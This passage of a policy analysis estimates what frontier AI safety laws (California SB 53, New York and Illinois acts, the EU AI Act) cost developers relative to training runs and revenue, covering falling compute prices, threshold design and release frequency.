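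| MiniMax | $51 million | $0.5 million | 1.6% |
| Z.ai | $18 million | $0.2 million | 0.7% |

In 2024, this percentage point would have cost OpenAI twelve times as much as the $1.5 million bill. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving paying customers and, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, up to $640 million on free access. One percent of the combined total is about $30 million for the six months.

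So supporters are wrong if they mean that all compliance costs are fixed, but these figures don't support the critics much either. Safeguards cost the most for companies with the most customers, unlike a fixed bill, which is hardest on small companies with few customers. A newcomer with little revenue would pay almost nothing for safeguards until people started to use its model, and by then it would have income from those users.

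The cost of protecting model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, falls somewhere in between. A developer needs secure systems and staff before it has any customers, and more of both as it adds data centres. No developer appears to have published what this costs. If security added 0.1% to OpenAI's $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, it would cost $50 million (own arithmetic, using an invented percentage). A company that releases its weights to everyone needs to protect them only until the release, so the same duty costs it much less.

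### What a delay costs

A compliance bill of $1.5 million is also small compared with some developers' weekly revenue. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of about $46 billion, which is $885 million a week, or $1.5 million every 17 minutes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that revenue rose to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week (own arithmetic).

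A week's delay to a new model would cost Anthropic less than a week's revenue, because customers would keep paying for older models. The useful comparison is the share of a week's revenue that Anthropic would have to lose for the delay to cost as much as compliance (own arithmetic).

| Revenue per year | Revenue per week | Loss equal to $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| $46 billion (Anthropic, second quarter of 2026) | $885 million | 0.17% of one week |
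| $13.07 billion (OpenAI, 2025) | $251 million | 0.6% of one week |
| $500 million (the states' revenue threshold) | $9.6 million | 16% of one week |
| $54 million (Z.ai, 2025 pace) | $1.04 million | All of ten days |

For the largest developers, then, almost any delay that loses customers costs more than the paperwork.

The true loss may be smaller than weekly revenue suggests. Anthropic spends about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, and it saves that money when it loses a sale. More importantly, it says demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity. A company already selling all the capacity it sets aside for customers may lose little by releasing a better model a week later. A rival with spare capacity would lose more, especially if its customers left for a competitor during the delay and didn't come back.

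The delay a law causes depends on what it requires before release. Under The Future Society's assumptions about failed evaluations, nine in ten models at 10^26 operations need a second three-month round, which makes the average extra wait 2.7 months. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue earns about $112 million in that time. If a tenth of that revenue depended on the new model, the delay would cost $11 million, seven times the compliance cost that the memo does count. Together, the two would be about 12% of Clark's $104 million training run (own arithmetic). At 10^25 operations, the expected extra wait is only about two weeks.

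Those assumptions apply to Article 28b, not to the state laws. California, New York and Illinois do not require government approval of each release, and a developer can write most of a transparency report while it finishes testing the model. It should therefore be able to avoid most delays by starting early. A long delay is more likely when a developer finds a serious risk during its assessment, and in that case the law is meant to cause the delay. It would be misleading to count the lost revenue as a cost without also counting the harm that the developer might have prevented.

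### What the law adds

The incremental cost of the law can be much lower than the full price of the work, which is what everything above counts. Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. The plan describes how the company evaluates the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic also commits to Risk Reports every three to six months in its voluntary safety policy. For a company that already does this, the law mainly adds deadlines, legal review and a required format.

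The Future Society's estimate assumes that the developer already has a testing team. A newcomer without one that had to hire five people for a full year at the memo's salaries would spend another $1.57 million. The table compares this newcomer with a company that already has a team and with a laboratory that would do 80% of the required work anyway. The arithmetic is our own, and the 80% and the size of the newcomer's team are assumptions.

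| Developer | Incremental cost at 10^25 | Share of the final run | Incremental cost at 10^26 | Share of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already does 80% of the work | $0.21 million | 2% | $0.31 million | 0.3% |
| Has a testing team, but does none of the extra work | $1.06 million | 10% | $1.53 million | 1.5% |
| Has no testing team | $2.63 million | 25% | $3.09 million | 3% |

The newcomer pays about ten times as much for compliance as the established laboratory does for a model of the same size. This is still a small share of the newcomer's training cost at the American threshold, but it is a quarter at the European one.

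The low incremental cost at established laboratories also depends on their voluntary practices, which can change. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible unless the whole industry adopts them. Mowshowitz reads the company's October 2026 share prospectus as playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety and as indicating that it would not slow the pace of development on its own. If competition led a laboratory to cut its testing, a law requiring that testing would cost it more than its current practice suggests.

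The same reasoning applies to the law's benefits. If a laboratory would have done all the work anyway, the law costs it almost nothing and makes its models hardly any safer, though it does let outsiders see and enforce what the laboratory does. Supporters who leave existing tests out of the law's cost can't then count those tests among its benefits.

### What developers disclose

No developer appears to have published what it spends on complying with AI laws, or on safety as a whole. One such budget would settle more of this than any of the estimates above. The most promising place to look is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware reports that the main costs in the filing are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research and evaluations would presumably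 fall under research and development, and the filters that run during use under the cost of serving customers.

Anthropic also treats its compute as one shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving, so an outsider cannot work out how much goes to safety tests. A separate compliance figure would be hard to produce even with full access to the accounts, because a developer may use the same test to check whether a model is ready to sell, meets the company's own safety policy and complies with California law. Someone would have to decide how much of the test's cost to assign to the law.

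## How falling compute prices change the ratio

Most of the ratios above use 2024 computing prices. Two trends have been making AI cheaper, but they affect compliance differently. As the price per operation falls, training a model at a fixed threshold costs less, which raises the ratio and brings less wealthy developers under the law. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability, so developers can build capable models that stay below the threshold.

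### A fixed threshold and a falling price

Suppose the number of operations a dollar buys grows by a fraction g each year, while the threshold T and the compliance cost C stay the same. After t years, the highest ratio that a covered developer can face is

R = C × (1 + g)^t ÷ (T × p)

where p is the price of an operation at the start. If that price falls by 30% a year, Clark's $104 million run costs $25 million after four years. The Future Society's bill of $1.53 million rises from 1.5% of the run to 6.1%, although the duties are the same (own arithmetic).

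The 30% is an illustration, but it is close to the measured rate. Epoch AI estimated the computing speed per dollar of AI chips sold in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, weighting chips by sales. Speed per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, the price of an operation falls by about a third each year. An older analysis by Epoch AI found slower progress, with performance per dollar doubling every 2.46 years for graphics chips in general and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning.

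The table applies each rate to the same run and the same bill for four years (own arithmetic).

| Trend | Yearly fall in the price of an operation | Cost of a 10^26 run after four years | $1.53 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older trend, all graphics chips | 25% | $34 million | 4.5% |
| Older trend, machine learning chips | 28% | $27 million | 5.6% |
| 2023–2025, low end | 26% | $30 million | 5.0% |
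| 2023–2025, central estimate | 33% | $21 million | 7.3% |
| 2023–2025, high end | 40% | $14 million | 11% |

At the central rate of price decline, the ratio doubles every 21 months. Compliance costs would have to fall to about $310,000 over four years to keep it at 1.5%. Part of a developer's actual compliance cost would fall, because tests run on its own chips get cheaper along with training. But The Future Society's estimate consists almost entirely of pay for staff and outside experts, which cheaper chips don't reduce.

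The same trend has a much larger effect at the European threshold. The cost of a run of 10^25 operations would fall from $10.4 million to $2.1 million, and The Future Society's lower compliance estimate of $1.06 million would rise from 10% of the cost of the final run to 50% (own arithmetic). If training cost were the right budget for comparison, the supporters' argument would fail at that share, and they would have to rely on research spending or revenue instead.

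### Rents rose in 2026

Epoch AI measured what buyers pay for chips. A small developer is more likely to rent them, and in 2026 rents went up.

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month. The firm attributes the rise to demand from AI agents, image and video generation and freely downloadable models, at a time when soaring memory prices led some data centre operators to delay or abandon new clusters. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, although most observers had expected Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to make the H100 cheap.

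The one-year price kept rising, and by October it was 60% higher than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, which also cites SemiAnalysis. If the starting price was $1.70, the October price was $2.72 (own arithmetic). That is close to the $2.74 recorded in mid-October by an index of actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53.

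The next table puts these rents into Clark's calculation, with his speed, efficiency and allowance for failures unchanged (own arithmetic).

| Measure of the H100's rent | Price per hour | Cost of a 10^26 run | $1.53 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's assumption, March 2024 | $2.00 | $104 million | 1.5% |
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $89 million | 1.7% |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $122 million | 1.3% |
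| Transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | $143 million | 1.1% |
| Advertised, October 2026 | $3.53 | $184 million | 0.8% |

For a developer renting H100s, then, the ratio at the threshold was lower in late 2026 than when Clark did his calculation. The ratio fell because computing became more expensive, which left the developer with less money for compliance and other expenses.

Other data also show rents rising, but the figures conflict. Two outlets reported figures from the data company Ornn, which Andreessen Horowitz had published. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. A Russian report, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 54%, 111% and 143% for the same chips, and 9% for the A100. The Russian report may have mixed up two comparisons. According to Asianet Newsable,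 Andreessen Horowitz also compared rents with what they would have been if chips lost value steadily over six years, and found them 9% to 143% higher, the same range as the Russian figures. The Russian report also describes a fall of about 23% in H100 rents during the first quarter, while SemiAnalysis reports that one-year contract rents rose in that period. Rents for short rentals and year-long contracts can move differently, so anyone estimating p should state which they use.

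Switching to a newer chip may not lower the cost of compute. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) shows the median advertised price of the newest group of chips rising from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. A chip at $5.45 has to do about twice as much useful work per hour as an H100 at $2.74 to match its cost per operation (own arithmetic). The comparison is rough because the group includes a gaming card and the mix of listings changes from month to month. SemiAnalysis says H100s can still offer the best value for training.

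Rents above the cost of buying and running new chips give suppliers a reason to build more data centres, so the long fall in the price of an operation will probably resume. Prices in 2026 are therefore not good evidence that cheaper computing has stopped being a problem for fixed thresholds. But the price does not reliably fall by a third every year. If the 49% trend had held from March 2024 to October 2026, Clark's run would have come down to about $37 million, roughly a quarter of what it cost on H100s at the October transaction price (own arithmetic).

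### Better algorithms let capable models escape

Algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, but it does not appear in the formula for the ratio. A developer that still trains with 10^26 operations pays the same for them, however much more capable the resulting model is.

If progress has the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, an estimate mentioned earlier, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in two and a half years and 2.5 × 10^24 in four (own arithmetic). A developer that needed only that ability would fall outside the American laws almost at once and below the European threshold after two and a half years. Its compliance cost under those thresholds would then be zero, which would benefit the developer but disappoint anyone who wanted the law to cover that ability.

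*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a federal agency that would approve frontier models before release. The proposal depends on the cost of reaching dangerous capabilities not falling too quickly. It counts the small number of models to regulate as an advantage, and attributes that number to the large investment these capabilities require. But it also says that training compute has grown more than fourfold a year and that algorithms have improved about as fast. It therefore lists the possibility that the compute threshold might not filter out safe models among its five main challenges, and asks for research into better filters.

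If operations per dollar grow 49% a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, an ability that costs $150 million to train today would cost about $0.8 million in four years (own arithmetic). Cheaper chips alone would bring the cost down to $30 million, and better algorithms alone to $3.7 million. The $0.8 million run would use about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, too few for either the European or the American threshold to apply. An estimate that a $150 million ability will soon cost $1 million therefore can't be used to work out the compliance ratio at the threshold.

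*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, had been falling five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. This is the cost of running a finished model on the test. The cost of training a new model with 10^26 operations does not fall at that rate.

### The leader and the company just above the threshold

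The leading developers spend their savings from falling prices, and a great deal of new money, on training larger models, so falling prices do not raise their ratio of compliance cost to training cost. Epoch AI assumed in its 2025 median projection that the compute used in the largest run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. If operations per dollar grow 49% a year, the cost of the largest run roughly triples each year.

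Two hypothetical companies each begin with a $104 million training run at 10^26 operations. One then increases its compute at the same pace as the leading developers, while the other stays at the threshold. Each trains one model a year and pays $1.53 million to comply (own arithmetic).

| Year | Run at the threshold | Ratio | Leader's run | Ratio | Both companies together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
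| 0 | $104 million | 1.5% | $104 million | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | $47 million | 3.3% | $990 million | 0.15% | 0.29% |
| 4 | $21 million | 7.3% | $9.4 billion | 0.02% | 0.03% |

The last column shows total compliance cost as a share of total training cost, as an industry-wide estimate would. This ratio falls by a factor of about 45 while the smaller company's ratio rises fivefold. An average weighted by spending is therefore almost useless for judging whether a threshold is fair to the smallest company it covers. Even if the leader's compliance cost grew tenfold because its larger model needed more testing, its ratio would be only 0.16%.

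Real leaders will not follow the table exactly. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5. But their budgets have grown. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of compute for training, research and internal purposes in the first half of 2026, compared with at least $1.2 billion a year earlier.

For a company at the threshold, the ratio depends heavily on which law applies. If the lighter duties in California, New York and Illinois cost a company with little revenue a hypothetical $200,000 a year, its ratio would rise from 0.2% to about 1% in four years (own arithmetic). Europe has no lighter tier, so the 50% calculated above for 10^25 operations is more worrying.

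A company this close to the threshold can also avoid compliance costs by training with slightly less compute. For a planned run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations, a cut of about 5% would be enough. At the rate of progress assumed above, about 19 days of algorithmic improvement would make up the difference (own arithmetic). If compliance costs 1.5% as much as the run, few developers would redesign their training to avoid it. At 7%, more might, and the law would then not apply to some of the models it was written to cover.

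### How many models will cross the thresholds

Two groups projected in spring 2025 how many models would exceed the thresholds. Epoch AI first estimated the total compute of the largest training run by multiplying hardware spending by the computing speed a dollar buys and by the length of the run. It then distributed other models below that run, following the pattern of releases since 2010, and counted those above each threshold. Besides the median projection, it calculated two extremes, one in which investment stalls and one in which it booms. Epoch AI reduced its investment figures after the first version implied an unreasonable demand for electricity in 2030.

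Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started with all the compute used for AI, which they assumed grows about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The largest model of the year took between 5% and 50% of the total, and this wide range is one reason their results vary so much.

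| Projection | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 (two scenarios) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 (two scenarios) |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 (90% interval) |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 (90% interval) |

The two forecasts agree fairly well. Assuming steady growth between Epoch AI's two central estimates, there would be about 118 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, which is inside Kumar and Manning's interval (own arithmetic). This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because both forecasts used Epoch AI's database of notable models. That database leaves out many smaller models, and Epoch AI counts a base model and its later fine-tuned versions as one. Kumar and Manning also say that their numbers are not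 counts of the models that the EU AI Act covers.

Neither projection shows how many small companies the laws will cover. In Epoch AI's median scenario, spending on the largest cluster of chips grows about threefold a year, so most of the 4.6-fold growth in compute comes from developers spending more. Both projections count models, so a large company's tenth model above 10^26 raises the count as much as a newcomer's first. It would help to know how many developers will have their most expensive run near the threshold, but neither group projected that number.

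The projections are also hard to check. According to Kumar and Manning, there were two public models above 10^26 operations and about 30 above 10^25 in April 2025, but there seems to be no reliable public count for late 2026. According to the law firm article on Illinois cited earlier, only a handful were above 10^26 in July, which is closer to Epoch AI's pessimistic scenario of about 10 by 2027 than to its median of 30. But a law firm's passing remark is weak evidence, and a database that depends on public information will lag behind what the laboratories have trained.

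### What other tests would do

Lawmakers who want to protect the company just above the threshold could replace the fixed number of operations, but the effects of the alternatives differ greatly as compute prices fall. The table shows the smallest training run or company that each would cover, now and after four years of the trends in the two-company example. It uses a compliance cost of $1.06 million for runs at 10^25 operations and $1.53 million in other cases (own arithmetic).

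| Test | Smallest case now | Compliance share | Smallest case after four years | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | $10.4 million run | 10% | $2.1 million run | 50% |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | $104 million run | 1.5% | $21 million run | 7.3% |
| More than $100 million, adjusted for inflation | $100 million run | 1.5% | $100 million run | 1.5% |
| More than a tenth of the largest run | $10.4 million run | 10% | $940 million run | 0.16% |
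| More than $500 million in revenue | $500 million company | 0.3% of revenue | $500 million company | 0.3% of revenue |

A dollar test that rises with inflation holds the ratio steady, provided that the costs of lawyers and evaluators rise no faster than inflation. However, it exempts increasingly capable models. After four years, $100 million would buy about 4.7 × 10^26 operations, and each operation would achieve more than it does today. The test also requires someone to choose a price for compute. The chip-hours for a run of 10^26 operations on H100s cost $95 million at the October 2026 transaction price and $123 million at the advertised price (own arithmetic, without Clark's allowance for failures). That difference alone could have decided whether SB 1047 covered the run.

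Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that stays at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around a steady count, and the ratio of compliance cost to training cost for developers behind the leaders would fall as the leaders' training runs grew.

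A relative threshold has less obvious drawbacks. A developer would need to know how much compute its largest rival had used, which rivals often keep secret, and a rival's announcement could change the developer's duties halfway through a training run. A relative threshold could also be stricter than a fixed one. If Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, had been the largest run in mid-2025, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25, less than half of California's. And a model dangerous enough to regulate at the frontier would fall below the threshold once the largest runs had grown enough, even though it was no safer than before.

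Chip prices do not affect a revenue test, but in the three states that test determines only which companies face the heavier duties. As computing gets cheaper, small companies will therefore continue to enter the lower tier.

### The review of the European threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to change the EU threshold when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the "state of the art".

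Those two developments call for opposite changes to the threshold. The Commission would have to raise it by about 49% a year to keep the compliance ratio constant as chips improve, but lower it by about 60% a year to keep covering the same abilities as algorithms improve (own arithmetic, using the rates above). The phrase "state of the art" suggests following the frontier upwards, as governments have also asked. Raising the threshold once, to 10^26, would offset almost six years of falling prices at the 49% rate.

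In January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to revise the threshold before the duties for general-purpose models began that August, in a document that also called for measures to help European AI start-ups (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, France and Germany were both pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). France had an obvious interest, since on Epoch AI's estimates a threshold of 10^26 would exclude both of the Mistral models discussed earlier. That does not make the argument wrong, because companies like Mistral are the ones for which compliance is a noticeable share of training cost.

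Bertuzzi reports that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as well as governments with companies to protect, favoured a revision. The experts also wanted developers to be able to rebut the presumption that their model poses a systemic risk. This would help a company whose model is large but harmless, though preparing a rebuttal costs money too. In October 2025, Erben, Negele and colleagues proposed in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* that regulators and expert groups review the threshold at regular intervals. Regular reviews would suit both trends better than a single increase, since nobody knows how far prices will have fallen by 2030.

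The Commission has moved slowly on revising the threshold. It planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. An internal note from early 2026 listed the review among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to a change in April, although he expected tens of models to pass 10^25 operations within months. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems but did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

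## How frequent releases change the ratio

The ratios above assume that a developer releases one covered model a year. A developer that trains one expensive model and then updates it several times may have to file a new report for each update, even though the updates add little to its training cost. The effect on the ratio depends on which duties recur with each release and how much of the training is new.

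### What triggers each duty

In all three states, the framework that a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" covers all its frontier models, so its cost hardly depends on the number of releases. Other duties recur at set intervals, such as reviewing the framework "at least once per year" and summarizing internal risks "every three months", unless the developer arranges another schedule. According to AGORA's copy of California's law, the developer can choose that schedule and notify the state, whereas in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it.

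The transparency report is the main duty that recurs with each release. A developer must publish one before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". All three states use these words. New York's original RAISE Act had no equivalent report, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), so the amendment that replaced the state's spending test also introduced a cost for each release.

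| Trigger | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming a large frontier developer | Publish a framework | Publish a framework; file a disclosure statement | Publish a framework (from 2028); file a disclosure statement |
| The calendar | Review the framework every year; summarise internal risks every three months | As in California, plus a new disclosure statement every two years and a share of the state's costs | As in California, plus a new disclosure statement and an audit every year |
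| A release | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report with machine-readable risk summaries |
| Another event | Report safety incidents; publish a changed framework within 30 days | As in California, with a shorter deadline for incidents | As in New York |

Besides their basic transparency and incident reports, developers below $500 million in revenue have a small yearly duty in California. Like every frontier developer, they must tell employees who handle safety risks about their whistleblower rights. They can do this with a workplace poster or a yearly written notice, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

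A model counts as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Using it inside the company does not count, nor does sharing it with outsiders mainly for evaluation. A laboratory that trains ten versions and releases two would therefore write two transparency reports, though its quarterly summaries might have to cover the other eight.

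Some costs don't fit neatly into one row. The Illinois audit happens once a year, but the Illinois General Assembly's text requires the auditor to check compliance with the whole section on frameworks and transparency reports. Ten releases mean ten reports to check, so the fee may well rise with the number of releases. New York divides the cost of administering its act among the large frontier developers. Each company's share depends on how many others there are and on how the state divides the bill, which the act specifies only as "pro rata".

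The enacted Illinois text leaves unclear when transparency reports are first required, so a developer could have to produce them there a year before the framework.

### What counts as a substantial modification

None of the three laws defines "substantially modified", as Mondaq points out for Illinois, which leaves much of the decision to the companies. A large developer's framework must describe "how the large frontier developer determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough" to need a new report. The developer could, for example, use the amount of extra training, a change in test scores or a new dangerous ability.

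This gives the developer much control over its costs. If it releases ten updates a year and its definition covers three of them, it writes three reports. But the definition is public, and the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. New York's act also has a section on rulemaking, which the state might use to narrow the term.

A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has no such definition, so it must decide each time what "substantially" means. The uncertainty costs it little, because its report covers only seven basic items. If each report took 40 hours at $200 an hour, ten reports a year would cost $80,000 (own arithmetic; the hours are a guess).

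The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers models with systemic risk, requires a full risk assessment "at least before placing the model on the market". The developer must repeat the assessment under conditions listed in the Code, and must report to the AI Office what it has done. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests, which may be automated, at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies in its framework. These can be dates, amounts of training compute, stages of development or changes in who has access to the model. So the European developer also decides some of its own triggers, but it has to keep testing between releases.

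### The yearly cost

Let A be a developer's fixed yearly cost, including its framework and calendar duties, n the number of releases that require a report, and v the cost of each one. The yearly compliance cost is then

A + n × v

To get a compliance ratio, divide this by what the developer spends on final training in the year. If it trains one base model for B dollars and each update costs m dollars, the ratio is

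R = (A + n × v) ÷ (B + n × m)

Suppose A is $1 million, v is $0.5 million, the base model costs $104 million and each update costs $2 million. The developer never releases the base model on its own, so n is the number of updates. With one update, compliance costs $1.5 million and training costs $106 million, a ratio of 1.4%. With ten updates, the figures are $6 million and $124 million, and the ratio is 4.8%. (If it also released the base model and wrote a report for it, the ratios would be 1.9% and 5.2%.)

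The result is very different if each release is a new $104 million run (own arithmetic).

| Releases in the year | Compliance cost | Ratio if all are updates to one base | Ratio if each is a new full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.5 million | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 2 | $2 million | 1.9% | 0.96% |
| 5 | $3.5 million | 3.1% | 0.67% |
| 10 | $6 million | 4.8% | 0.58% |
| 20 | $11 million | 7.6% | 0.53% |

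As a developer does more full runs a year, it spreads A over more training, and the ratio falls towards v divided by the cost of a run, or 0.48%. As it releases more updates a year, the ratio rises towards v divided by the cost of an update, or 25%, but it would take 32 updates a year to pass 10%. Frequent updates therefore weaken the supporters' argument at the American threshold but don't refute it.

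Frequent updates raise the ratio more at the European threshold. With a base model that costs $10.4 million, updates at $0.2 million each and the same compliance costs, the ratio is 14% for one update and 48% for ten (own arithmetic).

A developer can also use a base model for more than a year. If the developer in the first example trains a new one every second year and releases ten updates each year, it spends $12 million on compliance and $144 million on training over the two years, a ratio of 8.3%. In the year without a new base model, it spends $6 million on compliance and only $20 million on final training, a ratio of 30%. A single year's ratio can therefore mislead, because the developer's ability to pay hasn't changed.

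Compliance is a smaller share of a broader budget. Based on the shares that Denain and Wu found, a company that spends $124 million on final training spends roughly $550 million to $1.3 billion on all its research computing. The $6 million for ten updates is 0.5% to 1.1% of that. In the three states, a company that owes the full report has more than $500 million in revenue, so $6 million is less than 1.2% of its revenue. The research computing range and the percentages are this report's own calculations.

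The split between the fixed cost A and the per-update cost v matters as much as their sum. The Future Society's estimate for a model at 10^26 operations also comes to about $1.5 million, but most of that pays for evaluating the model. If only the quality management system counts as fixed, A is about $0.36 million and v about $1.17 million. The ratio is still 1.4% for one update, but 9.7% for ten, twice the figure in the first example (own arithmetic, at the memo's exchange rate). This assumes that every update needs a full evaluation, which is unlikely for small changes.

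### How often developers release

No public count of 2026 releases appears to separate new base models from updates to old ones. Epoch AI's older list of models above 10^25 operations gives a rough idea of the pace. From March 2023 to the middle of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released 19 of the 33 models on it, or a little under three a year each. The other nine developers averaged about 0.7 a year each (own arithmetic).

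Both figures are probably too low for this purpose, because the list leaves out some updates and several of the developers first appear on it well after March 2023. But the large difference between the two groups suggests that the companies with the most releases also have the most money.

In the example, three releases a year would put the ratio at 0.8% if each had its own full training run, and at 2.3% if all three shared a base model. With ten releases, the range is 0.6% to 4.8% (own arithmetic). Outsiders can fairly easily count releases from a company's announcements. To narrow the range, they also need to know which releases share a base model, but developers can leave that out of a transparency report because the state laws don't list it.

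Frequent releases also raise the ratio less for leading developers, because their training runs are larger. If the base model cost $390 million, the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, ten $2 million updates would bring the ratio to only 1.5% (own arithmetic).

### The first year of SB 53

The $0.5 million for v is an assumption, and developers may be able to keep the real figure down. A system card can serve as the report, so a company that already writes one for each release mainly has to check that nothing is missing. The state laws do not prescribe which tests to run for the report, so a large part of v depends on what the company has promised in its own framework.

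The public record from the first year is mostly about those frameworks. In the post introducing its plan for SB 53, Anthropic also asked for a federal rule requiring developers to publish system cards at deployment and update them "if models are substantially modified". Updating a card should be cheaper than writing a new one, but this proposal also does not define "substantially modified".

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. Mondaq describes the framework as expressly designed to match the requirements of all three states, and advises other developers to run a single programme for all of them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly from the European Code and secondarily from SB 53 and existing company policies, so a newcomer could begin with one document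 for both Europe and the United States.

The savings from shared documents grow with the number of releases. If each of the three states required a separate $0.5 million report for each update, ten updates would cost $16 million including the fixed cost, or 13% of training cost. If one report served all three states and adapting it added a tenth to its cost, the total would be $6.5 million, or 5.2% (own arithmetic; the tenth is invented). The real laws are much closer to the second case because their transparency report requirements are nearly identical. The main addition in Illinois is the machine-readable format.

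None of this shows what a report costs. A company that adds a few pages to an existing system card may not have recorded the hours spent on them, and a company with no system card would have to run the tests first.

### Lighter treatment of similar models

A small update changes a model less than a new training run does, so it seems reasonable to require less testing. Under the European Code, a developer doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", and it gets some exemptions for a model about as safe as one already assessed.

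The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that a developer need not publish summaries of its framework and model report for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". The larger saving is on independent external evaluation, which such a model may not need, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki (a weak source, since it is a copy of a Wikipedia article). The developer would have to show that the model is similar to one that already complies, partly by comparing their benchmark scores.

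In The Future Society's estimates for a model trained with 10^26 operations, external evaluation makes up about 38% of the compliance cost per model. If nine of ten updates could skip it, the ratio of compliance cost to training cost for all ten would fall from 9.7% to 6.5% (own calculation). Reusing the internal tests as well would lower it further. The estimates are for a different law, so this is only a rough guide to how much an exemption could save.

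Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, calls the exemption a "pretty broad ranging clause" in *The EU Code of Practice*. A broad exemption saves more money but makes a dangerous change easier to miss, because two models with similar benchmark scores can differ in an ability that the benchmarks do not measure. The exemption also helps established developers most, because a newcomer's first model has no earlier version for comparison.

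The recitals to the European Code's safety chapter say that small and medium-sized companies, start-ups and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" should be able to comply in simpler ways, and that the smaller providers may be exempt from some reporting commitments. The European Commission text also encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. The recitals qualify the earlier point that Europe has no lighter tier, but they are less firm than rules and give no figure for what a small company would save.

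### Automated compliance

Much of v pays for running tests, collecting the results and writing them up, all of which is done on a computer. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that AI systems will be able to do an increasing share of this work cheaply. Its two authors say they disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that compliance costs should fall as the technology improves.

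Their argument starts from AI companies' goal of building agents that can do a wide range of computer-based tasks. If the companies succeed, the agents will also be able to do compliance tasks. They could attack a model to find its weaknesses, run safety tests, help protect its weights, file transparency reports, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators. Some developers already automate part of their testing.

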